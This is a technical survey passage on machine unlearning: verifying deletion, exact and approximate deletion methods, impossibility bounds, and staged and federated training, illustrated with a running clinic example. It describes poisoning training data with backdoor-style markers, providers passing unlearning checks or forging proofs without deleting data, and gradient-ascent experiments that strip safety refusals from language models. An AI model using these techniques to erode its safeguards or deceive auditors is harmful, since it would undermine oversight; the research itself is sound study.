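Data owners can plant markers before training. For example, someone who uploads photos could add a small symbol to some of them and give those photos a wrong label, so that the model learns to connect the symbol with that label. After asking for deletion, the owner tests the model on photos with the symbol. If it still gives the planted label, the provider probably did not delete the photos. The owner can repeat the test to reduce the chance that the result is a coincidence. Markers cannot help people whose data is already in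 a model, and they directly test only whether the marked examples were deleted.

Checks on ordinary outputs need no preparation, but a provider can pass them without deleting anything. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) deceived such checks about 97% of the time while leaving the models' internal representations unchanged. They propose comparing those representations before and after a deletion, which was correct in roughly 95% to 99% of their tests. The verifier must run both models in a system that exposes their internal activity. The method also does not show that the provider serves customers with the inspected model.

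An auditor who can run the training and unlearning algorithms, rather than only inspect the finished model, can test a claimed ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) run training and unlearning repeatedly to look for evidence against the claim. This test can refute the claim but cannot confirm it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a determined provider can pass checks based on training logs and checks based on markers while keeping information from the forget set, even if the verifier allows no error when repeating the logged training steps.

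Cryptographic proofs come closest to the audit of procedures that Thudi and colleagues call for. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) requires the provider to prove that it trained the model on a fixed dataset, that it ran an agreed unlearning method, and that the deleted record is not in the new dataset. Anyone can check these proofs without repeating the training. In the clinic's case, they would show that the clinic computed 126 from a fixed list of nine records that did not include Dana's. Further proofs after each update would show that the clinic had not put her record back.

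Such a proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed method correctly. One method that Eisenhofer and colleagues implement records the updates made with each example and subtracts them when someone asks for deletion. It leaves later updates in place, although they also depended on that example. A provider could therefore give a valid proof even though some of the example's influence remains.

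The computation these proofs require is another obstacle. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on linear and logistic regression and simple neural networks. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which develops less computationally demanding proofs for approximate unlearning in personalized models, calls proofs of full retraining impractical. It also warns that such a proof can be valid while the model still contains information from the forget set, because the provider can exploit the randomness in batch selection. A proof therefore needs to cover how the provider chose each batch as well as what it computed. Thudi and colleagues expected this problem and suggested restricting where training data may come from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defenses against two published forging methods, but it does not rule out new ones.

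Eisenhofer and colleagues' guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats by adding the deleted data again under a false identity. The system would treat that data as a new record. A public register of all added data could reveal the match, but it could not show whether the clinic had invented a patient or recruited someone else with a reading of 166.

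## How the model family changes what deletion requires

Each of these definitions takes the training procedure A as given, so the same equation can be trivial to satisfy for one kind of model and impossible for another, depending on what training stores besides the model.

### Models built from sums

Suppose the clinic fits a straight line that predicts blood pressure from age. The best line depends only on five totals: the number of patients, the sum of their ages, the sum of the squared ages, the sum of the readings, and the sum of age times reading. When Dana withdraws, the clinic subtracts Dana's share from each total and recalculates the line, which gives exactly the same result as retraining without Dana's data. With d features instead of one, Ginart and colleagues note that known techniques can delete an example from such a fit in about d² operations, however large the dataset is.

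Most other losses do not reduce to a few totals. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues' correction stores d² numbers, and *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* reduces this to about d by running gradient descent when a deletion request arrives. However, Koloskova and colleagues point out that the gradient descent method's guarantee assumes there is a single best model, which excludes practically all neural networks.

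### Clustering with rounded centers

The k-means algorithm sorts data into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. Deleting one point moves a center slightly, which can reassign other points and move other centers, so subtracting the point from its cluster's average is not enough.

Ginart and colleagues changed the algorithm so that most deletions leave the centers unchanged. After each iteration, the algorithm rounds the centers to a grid with a random offset. For example, if a cluster has 1,000 blood-pressure readings between 80 and 200, deleting one moves the average by at most 0.12. With grid lines 5 points apart, the chance that this changes the rounded average is at most 2.4%. The algorithm saves its state at every iteration, so it can check whether a deletion would have changed any rounded center. If not,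 it keeps the centers and updates only its saved records. If so, or if the deleted point was one of the random starting centers, it retrains from scratch.

For a fixed grid, the expected time for a given number of deletions does not depend on the size of the dataset. A finer grid gives more accurate clusters but requires more frequent retraining, and the method may scale poorly to data with many features. A second algorithm splits the data into a tree of smaller clustering problems, so that a deletion affects only some of them. On six datasets, the two algorithms handled deletions on average over 100 times faster than retraining with standard k-means and produced clusters of similar quality.

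### Trees and shards

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as "is the patient over 50?". Training chooses each question by scoring the alternatives on the examples that reach that point. A developer who stores the counts behind these scores can update them after a deletion and check whether the same question still scores highest. If "over 50" sorts 800 of 1,000 patients correctly and the runner-up sorts 790, each deletion narrows the gap by at most one, so the runner-up needs at least ten deletions to catch up. If another question scores higher, the developer has to rebuild everything below that point from the stored examples. A decision forest combines many trees, and each needs the same check. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) cites two deletion methods designed for tree-based models, one by Brophy and Lowd and one by Schelter and colleagues.

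Neural networks have no such counts to update. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) instead limit how much of the training each example can affect. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. A deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard contained the example. Within a shard, training adds the data in slices and saves checkpoints, so retraining can restart from the last checkpoint before the deleted example's slice.

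With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires at most about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving is smaller when requests arrive together. Twenty examples chosen at random fall into about 13 different shards on average, so without the slices the developer would have to repeat about 64% of the training.

SISA's unlearning is exact relative to a retrained set of shard models, not a single network trained on all the remaining data. Each of the 20 models learns from only 5% of the data, which can reduce accuracy even if nobody withdraws their data. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) also lists the need to store many models as an obstacle to practical use.

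*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) keeps a single model but saves its weights after every step, along with a list of the examples in each batch. If a deleted example appeared in a batch, training resumes from that step. With 1,000 steps, batches of 100 and 10,000 weights, this takes about 10 million stored numbers. If the dataset has a million examples, at least nine in ten never entered a batch, so deleting them requires no retraining. A version that needs less storage keeps only the batch lists and the final model, about 110,000 numbers, but retrains fully if a deleted example appeared in a batch.

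### Two datasets, one model

All of these methods keep statistics, checkpoints or the data itself. A forget-only method receives just the trained model and the forget set. One common type trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only method can work for every learner, because two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

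This can happen if the clinic publishes a median. Suppose one clinic has the readings 100, 100, 130, 130 and 130, and another has 130, 130, 130, 160 and 160, so both publish 130. Two patients with readings of 130 then withdraw from each clinic. Retraining gives 100 at the first clinic and 160 at the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it must give the same answer, or the same distribution of answers if it is randomized.

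Randomizing the forget-only method does not solve the problem. Like Sekhari and colleagues, Radić and colleagues compare the result with the unlearner's output when it is given the retrained model and nothing to delete. They also require this comparison output to stay close to the retrained model, which rules out an unlearner that always returns 0. Suppose the comparison output is more than 10 points from the retrained model only 1% of the time. At one or more of the clinics, the forget-only method will be that far off at least half the time. With a tiny δ, e^ε must then be at least about 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. If the comparison output is that far off only 0.01% of the time, ε must be at least 8.5.

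The general theorem covers N datasets that give the same model but need models at least Δ apart after the same deletion. It measures closeness by Rényi divergence, which summarizes the ratio between two distributions' probabilities with a single number. A parameter α > 1 sets how much weight large ratios get. A limit on this divergence also implies (ε, δ)-unlearning, with a different ε. Let γ = (α − 1)/α, and let u be a limit on the chance that the comparison output lands more than some distance r, less than Δ/2, from where it should be. Then

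ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) · log(1 − u)

ε ≥ (1/γ) · log((N − 1)/N) − log u.

The first bound holds because one distribution has to divide its probability among N separate regions, one around each correct answer. The second holds because that distribution would have to place almost all of its probability inside every region at once. A similar bound applies if the original models are only nearly the same.

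Such collisions are common. Suppose τ labeled examples are always enough to single out one rule from a class of rules. Let the forget set contain τ + 1 copies of each example needed to single out some rule h₀, and let the retain set be at most τ examples that single out another rule, h₁. On the full dataset, h₀ makes at most τ mistakes and every other rule makes at least τ + 1, so any learner that minimizes mistakes returns h₀. After the deletion, it returns h₁. If the retain set had singled out a third rule, h₂, the original model would still have been h₀, but the model after deletion would have been h₂. With τ = 3, this takes at most 12 examples in the forget set and 3 in the retain set.

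Even linear models have this problem if the developer discards the totals. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose it fits one coefficient for each category of patient, and the outcomes are +1 or −1. A category with one +1 and one −1 gets a coefficient of 0, and so does a category with three of each. With a penalty of 1, deleting one +1 should change the coefficient to −1/2 in the first case and −1/6 in the second. The developer cannot tell from the fitted model alone which value is right, but could with a stored count for each category.

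### How much a model has to remember

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information about the data a model must contain to support forget-only deletion. Their simplest case is a threshold learner. Each training example is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, labeled negative below some cutoff and positive above it. The learner returns the smallest positive example. If someone deletes that example, the new threshold should be the second-smallest positive example, which the model does not contain.

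To count the bits, they divide the range into as many equal bins as there are examples and draw one example at random from each bin. With 1,000 examples, each bin has 1,000 possible values. To allow for 10 deletions, they label the first nine examples negative and the rest positive, so the learner returns the tenth as the threshold. Someone who knows this setup already knows that the threshold is in the tenth bin, so the model reveals only which of that bin's 1,000 values it is, or about 10 bits.

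If a request deletes the tenth example, retraining returns the eleventh. If it deletes the tenth and eleventh, retraining returns the twelfth, and so on up to the twentieth. (The proof adds negative examples to the shorter requests so that each deletes exactly 10.) A model that can handle all these requests exactly must therefore determine ten further values at about 10 bits each, or about 100 bits in total.

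For n examples, N possible values and m deletions, with m at most half of n, the model must contain at least

m · [log(N/n) − β · log(N/n − 1) − h(β)]

bits, where the logarithms are to base 2. Here β is a limit on the chance that the unlearned threshold differs from the retrained one, and h(β) is the entropy of an event with that probability. In the example, β = 0 gives 100 bits, and β = 0.1 still gives about 85. Supporting 500 exact deletions takes about 5,000 bits, half of what it would take to record all 1,000 values.

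The developer could store the next ten positive examples alongside the threshold. That would make deletion easy, but anyone who obtained the model would have ten more people's exact values.

### Support vector machines

A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Lu and colleagues illustrate how deleting a support vector can turn a previously irrelevant example into one and move the boundary sharply.

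Radić and colleagues use this to build two different datasets that produce the same model. For example, both might contain one positive example at (0.1, 0). The first also has positives at (0.1, 0.1) and negatives at (−0.1, −0.1), while the second has positives at (0.1, −0.1) and negatives at (−0.1, 0.1). If the boundary must pass through the origin, both datasets give the weights (10, 0). Without the shared example, the first gives (5, 5) and the second gives (5, −5), so the new boundaries are at right angles.

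These two weight vectors are 10 apart. Moving all the points ten times closer to the origin puts the vectors 100 apart, and this distance can grow without limit. The required ε therefore also has no upper limit for an unlearner that adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to a retrained model, even if only one example is ever deleted. Part of the distance comes from the lengths of the weight vectors, which do not affect classification. If the learner scales every weight vector to length 1, the two are only about 1.41 apart, and this construction no longer makes ε grow without limit. But the two boundaries are still at right angles, so no single boundary is correct for both cases.

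### Limits on any stored summary

An unlearner might do better with a separate file of stored information. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) ask how large that file must be if the developer does not keep the data. They study the simple task of deciding whether any rule in a given class fits all the remaining examples.

Thresholds show why the file can be large. Suppose there are positive examples at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 499.5, and each whole number from 1 to 500 either has a negative example or is empty. Deleting every positive below 499.5 reveals whether there is a negative at 500. Some threshold fits the remaining examples only if there is no negative at 500, because a negative there would lie above the positive at 499.5. Deleting the negative at 500, if there is one, and every positive below 498.5 reveals whether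 there is a negative at 499. Continuing downward reveals all 500 choices, so the stored file must contain at least 500 bits, although the original question had a one-bit answer.

The general bound uses the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of labeled examples in which the earlier examples never determine the label of the next. The file must have at least about as many bits as the smaller of the eluder dimension and the number of training examples. Up to a constant factor, this also holds for approximate unlearning with ε up to 1 and any fixed δ below 1/2. Linear classifiers have infinite eluder dimension, so their files must grow in proportion to the dataset. Lu and colleagues describe this as having to store the entire dataset, which slightly overstates the result, because the bound is only about one bit per example and recording an example may take many bits.

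The developer can store much less if the people in the dataset help. In the ticketed approach, each person receives a small file, called a ticket, at training time and returns it with a deletion request. For thresholds, the largest negative example and the smallest positive example summarize a group of examples, and two summaries can be merged into one. A ticket can therefore consist of a few such summaries, and its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. The developer needs to store just one bit. But each person holds information about other people's data.

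Limiting the number of deletions also reduces how much the developer needs to store. To prepare for one deletion, the developer can store every example whose removal would make the rest fit some rule. For a linear classifier with 10 features, that is at most 12 examples. For k deletions, the developer stores groups of k examples, and the maximum number of groups is about 12^k, or roughly 250,000 for five deletions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for linear classifiers, even with tickets.

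### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues avoid this storage problem by keeping the retain set. Their method continues training on it, with added noise:

1. If the vector of weights is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, on a batch from the retain set. If it is longer than C₁, shrink it to that length.
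3. Update the weights w to w − γ(g + λw) + noise. Here γ is the learning rate and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weights toward zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guarantee holds, then train normally on the retain set.

The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from the retrained model. After the first step, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use the same retain set, and the limit on the gradients controls how much further apart each update can push them. The noise gradually hides the difference. With λ = 0 and T noisy steps, noise with variance

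σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning. The variance needed is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁), and further noisy steps would need more noise each. The final round of normal training cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the forget set. A second version limits the length of the weights at every step instead of the gradients.

The method guarantees that its result looks like the output of the same noisy procedure applied to a retrained model. Unlike earlier methods, it does not require a convex or smooth loss, and the original model can come from any training algorithm. But it needs the retain set, and its noisy phase must use stochastic gradient descent. The guarantee covers a series of deletions only if later requests do not depend on the results of earlier ones.

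Koloskova and colleagues tested it with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random tenth of the data. For the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they used a network with about 20,000 parameters and counted the passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then training | Noisy fine-tuning, limited gradients | Noisy fine-tuning, limited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
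| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings over retraining shrink from as much as half at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%, and even 50% is low for this dataset. In one run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but normal training then overtook retraining within about one pass over the data. The paper takes this as a sign that useful information from the original model survived. However, the reported settings (γ = 0.01 and λ = 50) halve the weights at every step, leaving less than a billionth of their original size after 30 steps. The faster recovery may therefore come more from the new starting point than from what the original model had learned.

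Koloskova and colleagues also tested larger networks, but applied unlearning only to three new final layers. The rest of the network was trained on public data and stayed fixed, so it contained nothing to delete. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of image, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 in 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. Noise in every weight is harder to tolerate as networks grow, and they acknowledge that this may limit the method for very large models.

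A small ε also does not guarantee that a particular unlearned model will agree with a particular retrained model. Hsu and colleagues found leftover knowledge of more than 7% of forget-set images on CIFAR-10, meaning that an unlearned model correctly classified slightly altered versions of those images that a retrained model misclassified. Some disagreement is normal, though, since two retrained networks can also differ on such images.

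### Store more, keep the data or accept a weaker guarantee

A developer who stores more during training has to decide what to store before anyone withdraws, and has to update the stored information after each deletion. If the clinic corrects its published line but leaves Dana's reading in the five totals, the next update to the line will include that reading again.

Retraining, SISA and noisy fine-tuning all need the retain set, so the clinic must keep nine patients' readings in case a tenth withdraws. Some developers no longer have their training data or are not allowed to keep it. Basaran and colleagues use substitute data in that case, and their guarantee depends on how closely it resembles the original.

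Forget-only methods avoid both burdens, and the impossibility results do not rule them out for every model or request. Radić and colleagues attribute the successes of these methods so far to easy requests, models that change little after a deletion, substitutes for the missing data, or weaker definitions of unlearning. Lu and colleagues propose one such definition, under which a developer could store only a support vector machine's support vectors and retrain on those that remain after a deletion.

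## Staged and distributed training

Language models are trained in stages. After pretraining, these often include instruction tuning on examples of following requests and safety training on examples of refusing dangerous ones. Training on the same data in a different order can produce a different model. The notation used so far for the retrained model, A(D∖S), treats the training data as a single collection, so it is ambiguous unless the order is also specified.

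Suppose the clinic revises its published figure every month by moving it halfway to that month's average. The figure starts at 100, January's patients average 120 and February's average 140, so the figure moves to 110 and then to 125. If the February patients had come first, it would have moved to 120 and stayed there. Removing Dana's reading from the February group lowers that group's average to 136, and retraining then gives 123 in the first order and 119 in the second. Her reading had raised the figure by two points in the first order and by one point in the second.

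The definitions still work if D is an ordered list of datasets and A trains on them in that order. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that learn tasks in sequence, comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted tasks. But retraining requires the developer to repeat every stage that followed the deleted data. Later data may also depend on the earlier model, as with the clinic's second round of tests, and whoever runs the unlearning method may not know the order.

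### Gradient ascent on two training orders

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether a method that does not know the order of the training stages can still match the retrained model. They study forget-only methods that use gradients computed on the forget set, which they call local methods. Their standard of success is *retrain equivalence*, which requires the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set to be at most ε. This ε bounds the distance between two finished models, unlike the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares distributions.

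Their theorem concerns linear regression with many weights. Each training stage fits its own dataset but stays close to the previous weights. Given inputs X and outcomes y, it chooses the weights θ that minimize

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

With a single weight, one data point and μ = 1, this is the clinic's rule of moving halfway. Two models start from zero and train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent then takes t steps of size η on each model to increase its average squared error on the same k forget examples.

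The clinic example shows the problem if everyone from February withdraws. Only January's data remains, so retraining gives 110 in both orders. Gradient ascent pushes each figure away from February's 140, and with η = 0.05 each step increases the distance from 140 by 10%. The figure that starts at 125 takes about seven steps to reach 110, while the one that starts at 120 takes about four. Seven steps would bring the 120 down to 101, and four would bring the 125 down only to 118. After 50 steps, the difference between the two figures would grow from 5 points to almost 590.

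The proof extends this to many weights.

1. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. If the data comes from continuous distributions, Δ₀ almost certainly has some component in the directions that the forget examples span.
2. The forget examples' outcomes affect both models' updates equally, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. After t steps, the difference is Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵤᵀXᵤ and Xᵤ holds the forget examples' inputs.
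3. In directions outside that span, the difference stays fixed. Inside it, the difference grows at every step and eventually outweighs the rest.
4. A random test set with at least k examples almost certainly detects this growing part in the models' predictions.

After some number of steps t₀, the average squared difference d between the two models' predictions therefore satisfies

d ≥ (σ²‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

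Here m is the number of test examples, and PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the forget examples' span. The number ρ > 0 is an average growth rate per step (0.1 for the clinic), and σ > 0 measures how sensitive the test set is to differences in that span. Once d exceeds 4ε, the two models cannot both be within ε of the same retrained model.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only gradient ascent with the same number of steps for both models, whereas Radić and colleagues prove limits on all forget-only methods, even when training has no stages. Some of the exponential growth also comes from gradient ascent itself, because the clinic's 125 would keep falling past 110 after the seventh step even if nobody had tried the other order.

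The theorem also assumes that both orders share one retrained model as their reference. When only Dana withdraws, the two orders have different references, 123 and 119, so two different results could both be correct. But those references are a fixed distance apart while the models diverge exponentially, so at least one model must eventually end up far from its own reference. How soon this happens matters in practice because developers usually stop gradient ascent early, before it ruins the model.

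Yu and colleagues' theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set, change training to prepare for deletion, or have certificates that rely on greater access to the model or data. It therefore does not apply to SISA or to Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning.

### Four datasets in four orders

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, to see what happens within a few steps. They used four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, math problems with worked solutions, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three datasets always stayed in the same order.

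They then tried to remove the refusals from all 20 resulting models with three forget-only methods. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the responses in the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same, but more weakly as the probability falls below its level in the original model. SimNPO is a version of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model.

The table shows how far one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal across the trained wording and 20 rephrasings. A drop of 1 makes a refusal about 2.7 times less likely, and a negative number means refusals became more likely.

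| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The two largest models had a lower learning rate during unlearning, so the comparison that matters is within each row. In every row, the model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect*. It appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (Their text mentions one exception, but their results show two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models.)

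The clinic's figure also needed more steps when February came last, because no later month had moved it away from February's average. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that when a dataset comes last, no other training takes place between learning it and unlearning it. They also suggest that the falling learning rate at the end of training leaves the model especially well fitted to the last dataset. Some Llama models with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged during unlearning, so how likely a model was to give the refusals at the start does not explain everything.

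The order also affected abilities that the unlearning did not target. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the change in math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The gap was even wider for the smallest Qwen model, whose math accuracy under gradient ascent fell by 55 points when the refusals came last and rose by 2 points when they came first.

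Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for that Qwen model. The four orders differed clearly in the first few steps, but the uncertainty then grew. They also compared the orders with one another rather than with retrained models, so the results show that order matters but not how far each model ended up from its own retrained reference.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether training order affects how broadly a model forgets. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 unsafe requests, each with two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal. They trained on the three kinds of response in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent on one compliant wording. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the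 targeted wording became less likely.

### Using the training history

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for a model trained in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only gradients on the forget set, it ignores the training order, and it reaches retrain equivalence. A developer who has kept earlier checkpoints can use a method that takes the training order into account.

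In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on the forget set, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the final model. They tested the method on a small Llama model trained first on facts about fictional authors and then on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. The reference model went through both stages without the facts about the authors to be forgotten.

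A statistical test on the probabilities of right and wrong answers found no clear difference from the reference when the checkpoint came from before the model had seen any of the authors (p = 0.70 for the better of two checkpoints). The difference was clear when the checkpoint came from after the model had seen the authors but before it had seen the web text (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). Rezaei and colleagues think this is because a model that has already learned the forget set gives a poor estimate of that set's effect.

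The checkpoint can come from well before the model trains on the forget set. In tests on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier worked about as well as the last one. A checkpoint from 500 billion tokens into pretraining did worse, with 64% accuracy on the authors to be kept, compared with 82% for the last checkpoint.

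Some of a model's training history may be recoverable from the model itself. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish facts in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people not in the classifier's training data. After 30 more passes of fine-tuning on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, training the classifier required examples whose position in the training order was already known, and nobody has yet shown that such a signal is enough to correct an unlearning method.

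### How the training text presents a fact

Two models can also learn the same facts in the same order from differently written text. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then tried to remove some of those facts. They used gradient ascent and a version of the subtraction method that starts from the final model instead of an earlier checkpoint. Their score compares how quickly the targeted and retained facts faded, and 0.5 means that both faded at the same rate.

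Wu and colleagues found that models trained on three paraphrases of each fact usually unlearned more selectively than models trained on one description. The models trained on paraphrases did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons in tests with new wordings.

Removing one fact from a longer passage was much harder. For example, a passage might give a man's job, his birthplace and the names of his children, while the unlearning request covers only the children's names. On the dataset where targeted and retained facts shared passages, most scores were close to 0.5. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the forget set covered everything about certain people, because it then matched whole passages. Rewriting the passages as lists of separate sentences raised scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

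A developer could therefore make later removal easier by keeping sensitive facts in separate sentences. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict what people will ask to remove. They tested only fine-tuning, partly because the pretraining data of public models is not visible.

### When nobody can retrain the model

An outsider without a model's pretraining data cannot list all the training examples that an unlearning request covers, let alone retrain the model without them. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that unlearning in such models can be checked only by testing their behavior. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, suggest three kinds of substitute for a retrained model. They recommend comparing the unlearned model with the best available substitute and stating what that substitute does and does not approximate.

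A checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set can show how the model behaved without that data. For the clinic, January's figure of 110 is the exact reference if all of February's patients withdraw and no later months have been added. But if the clinic had also used March's data, January's figure would leave out those patients too. Similarly, if an unlearned language model differs from the checkpoint, deletion may have failed, or the model may just have learned something useful later. The checkpoint is also a poor guide to how much utility the unlearned model should have.

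A developer can instead repeat fine-tuning without the forget set, starting from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Any later stages have to be repeated too, as Rezaei and colleagues did with the web text. This gives a true retrained model for data that appeared only in fine-tuning, which is one reason researchers use fictional people. But a real novelist's books may also have been in the pretraining data. A match with this reference would then show that the fine-tuning copies no longer affect the model, but the pretraining copies still could.

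The third substitute is a smaller model retrained from scratch without the forget set. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models predict the effect of training data on larger ones by training models on ten data mixtures and measuring their loss on six test datasets. Losses for models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those for models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. Losses for models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computation, also tracked those of the largest models on four of the test datasets, but not on the other two, which were question-answering datasets.

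A smaller model can therefore suggest whether removing some data would raise or lower the larger model's loss, but not what that loss should be. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed entire data mixtures, so their results do not show that a small model would reveal the effect of removing a few documents. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that small models alone cannot establish whether a result holds at a larger scale or under a different training recipe, and that further experiments at the larger scale are needed.

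### Training shared among several parties

When several parties train a model together, deletion also has to deal with information that has already left the original owner. Suppose three clinics with no central coordinator each start with their own average, then repeatedly average their figures with their neighbors' until all three nearly agree. If Dana's reading raised one clinic's starting figure by 3 points, it raises all three final figures by about 1 point. Dana's clinic can correct its own figure, but the other two will still reflect the reading.

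*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines deletion for all participants' models together. Let D be the collection of N participants' datasets, and let S be a forget set from one of them. Training A(D) produces N models, one per participant. Unlearning is certified if it satisfies the two (ε, δ)-unlearning inequalities, with A(D∖S) as the reference, for every set R of possible combinations of N models.

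Checking each model separately would be a weaker test. For example, if one clinic adds a random number to its figure and another subtracts the same number, each figure looks noisy, but their average is exact.

The method works much like the three-clinic example. The participant who deletes data calculates a correction, adds noise and sends it through the network, and each of the N participants applies 1/N of it. The method assumes that repeated averaging has spread the deleted data's influence evenly. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

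All participants apply the same correction with the same noise, so the differences between their models stay as they were before the deletion. If training has not made the models identical, those differences may still depend on the deleted data, and someone who sees several models could measure them without noise by subtracting one model from another.

Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, instead limit what each participant can learn from its *view*, the messages it sends and receives. For every participant other than the one deleting data, the view during unlearning must be within ε and δ of the view produced by a certifying algorithm that never used the forget set. This allows them to add noise only at the participant deleting data. But the definition considers one view at a time, so it gives no direct guarantee if two participants combine their views.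 It also does not clearly cover messages from the original training, which another participant may have saved.

Timing matters in *vertical federated learning*, where the parties hold different information about the same people. Suppose a clinic has patients' blood-pressure readings and a pharmacy has their prescriptions. Each runs its own part of the model, and a coordinator adds up their scores. For one patient, the clinic might give scores of −1 for "healthy" and 1 for "at risk", and the pharmacy 0 and 3, for totals of −1 and 4. If the clinic withdraws its data, the coordinator can subtract its scores to get 0 and 3. The pharmacy's part still needs updating because it was trained to make predictions in combination with the clinic's scores.

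With the method in *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (Wang and Wang, 2025), the pharmacy can be offline when the deletion request arrives. The coordinator estimates how the pharmacy's scores would have changed, and the pharmacy updates its part of the model later, before the deletion deadline and the system's next predictions. Wang and Wang prove a guarantee for strongly convex losses, but the pharmacy's part still reflects the clinic's deleted data until it is updated.

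## What is to be removed: examples, knowledge or behaviour

The definitions so far assume that someone has already chosen the forget set. Dana names one reading, and the clinic removes its influence. But a developer who wants a chatbot to be useless for making nerve gas may have only a few hundred sample documents, and the chatbot may have learned the same ability from others that nobody has listed. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are two separate problems, which researchers have confused by calling both "unlearning".

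### Two models to match

Their argument starts from the difference between training, which lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which lowers its expected error on all examples from the same source, including ones it has never seen.

*Untraining* is data deletion. It reverses training on the forget set S, and its reference is A(D∖S), the retrained model used in (ε, δ)-unlearning. *Unlearning*, as Triantafillou and colleagues use the word, is a form of knowledge removal that reverses what the model learned about a whole concept or behavior. Here S is a representative sample of S_full, the set of all training examples of that concept or behavior, and the reference is A(D∖S_full).

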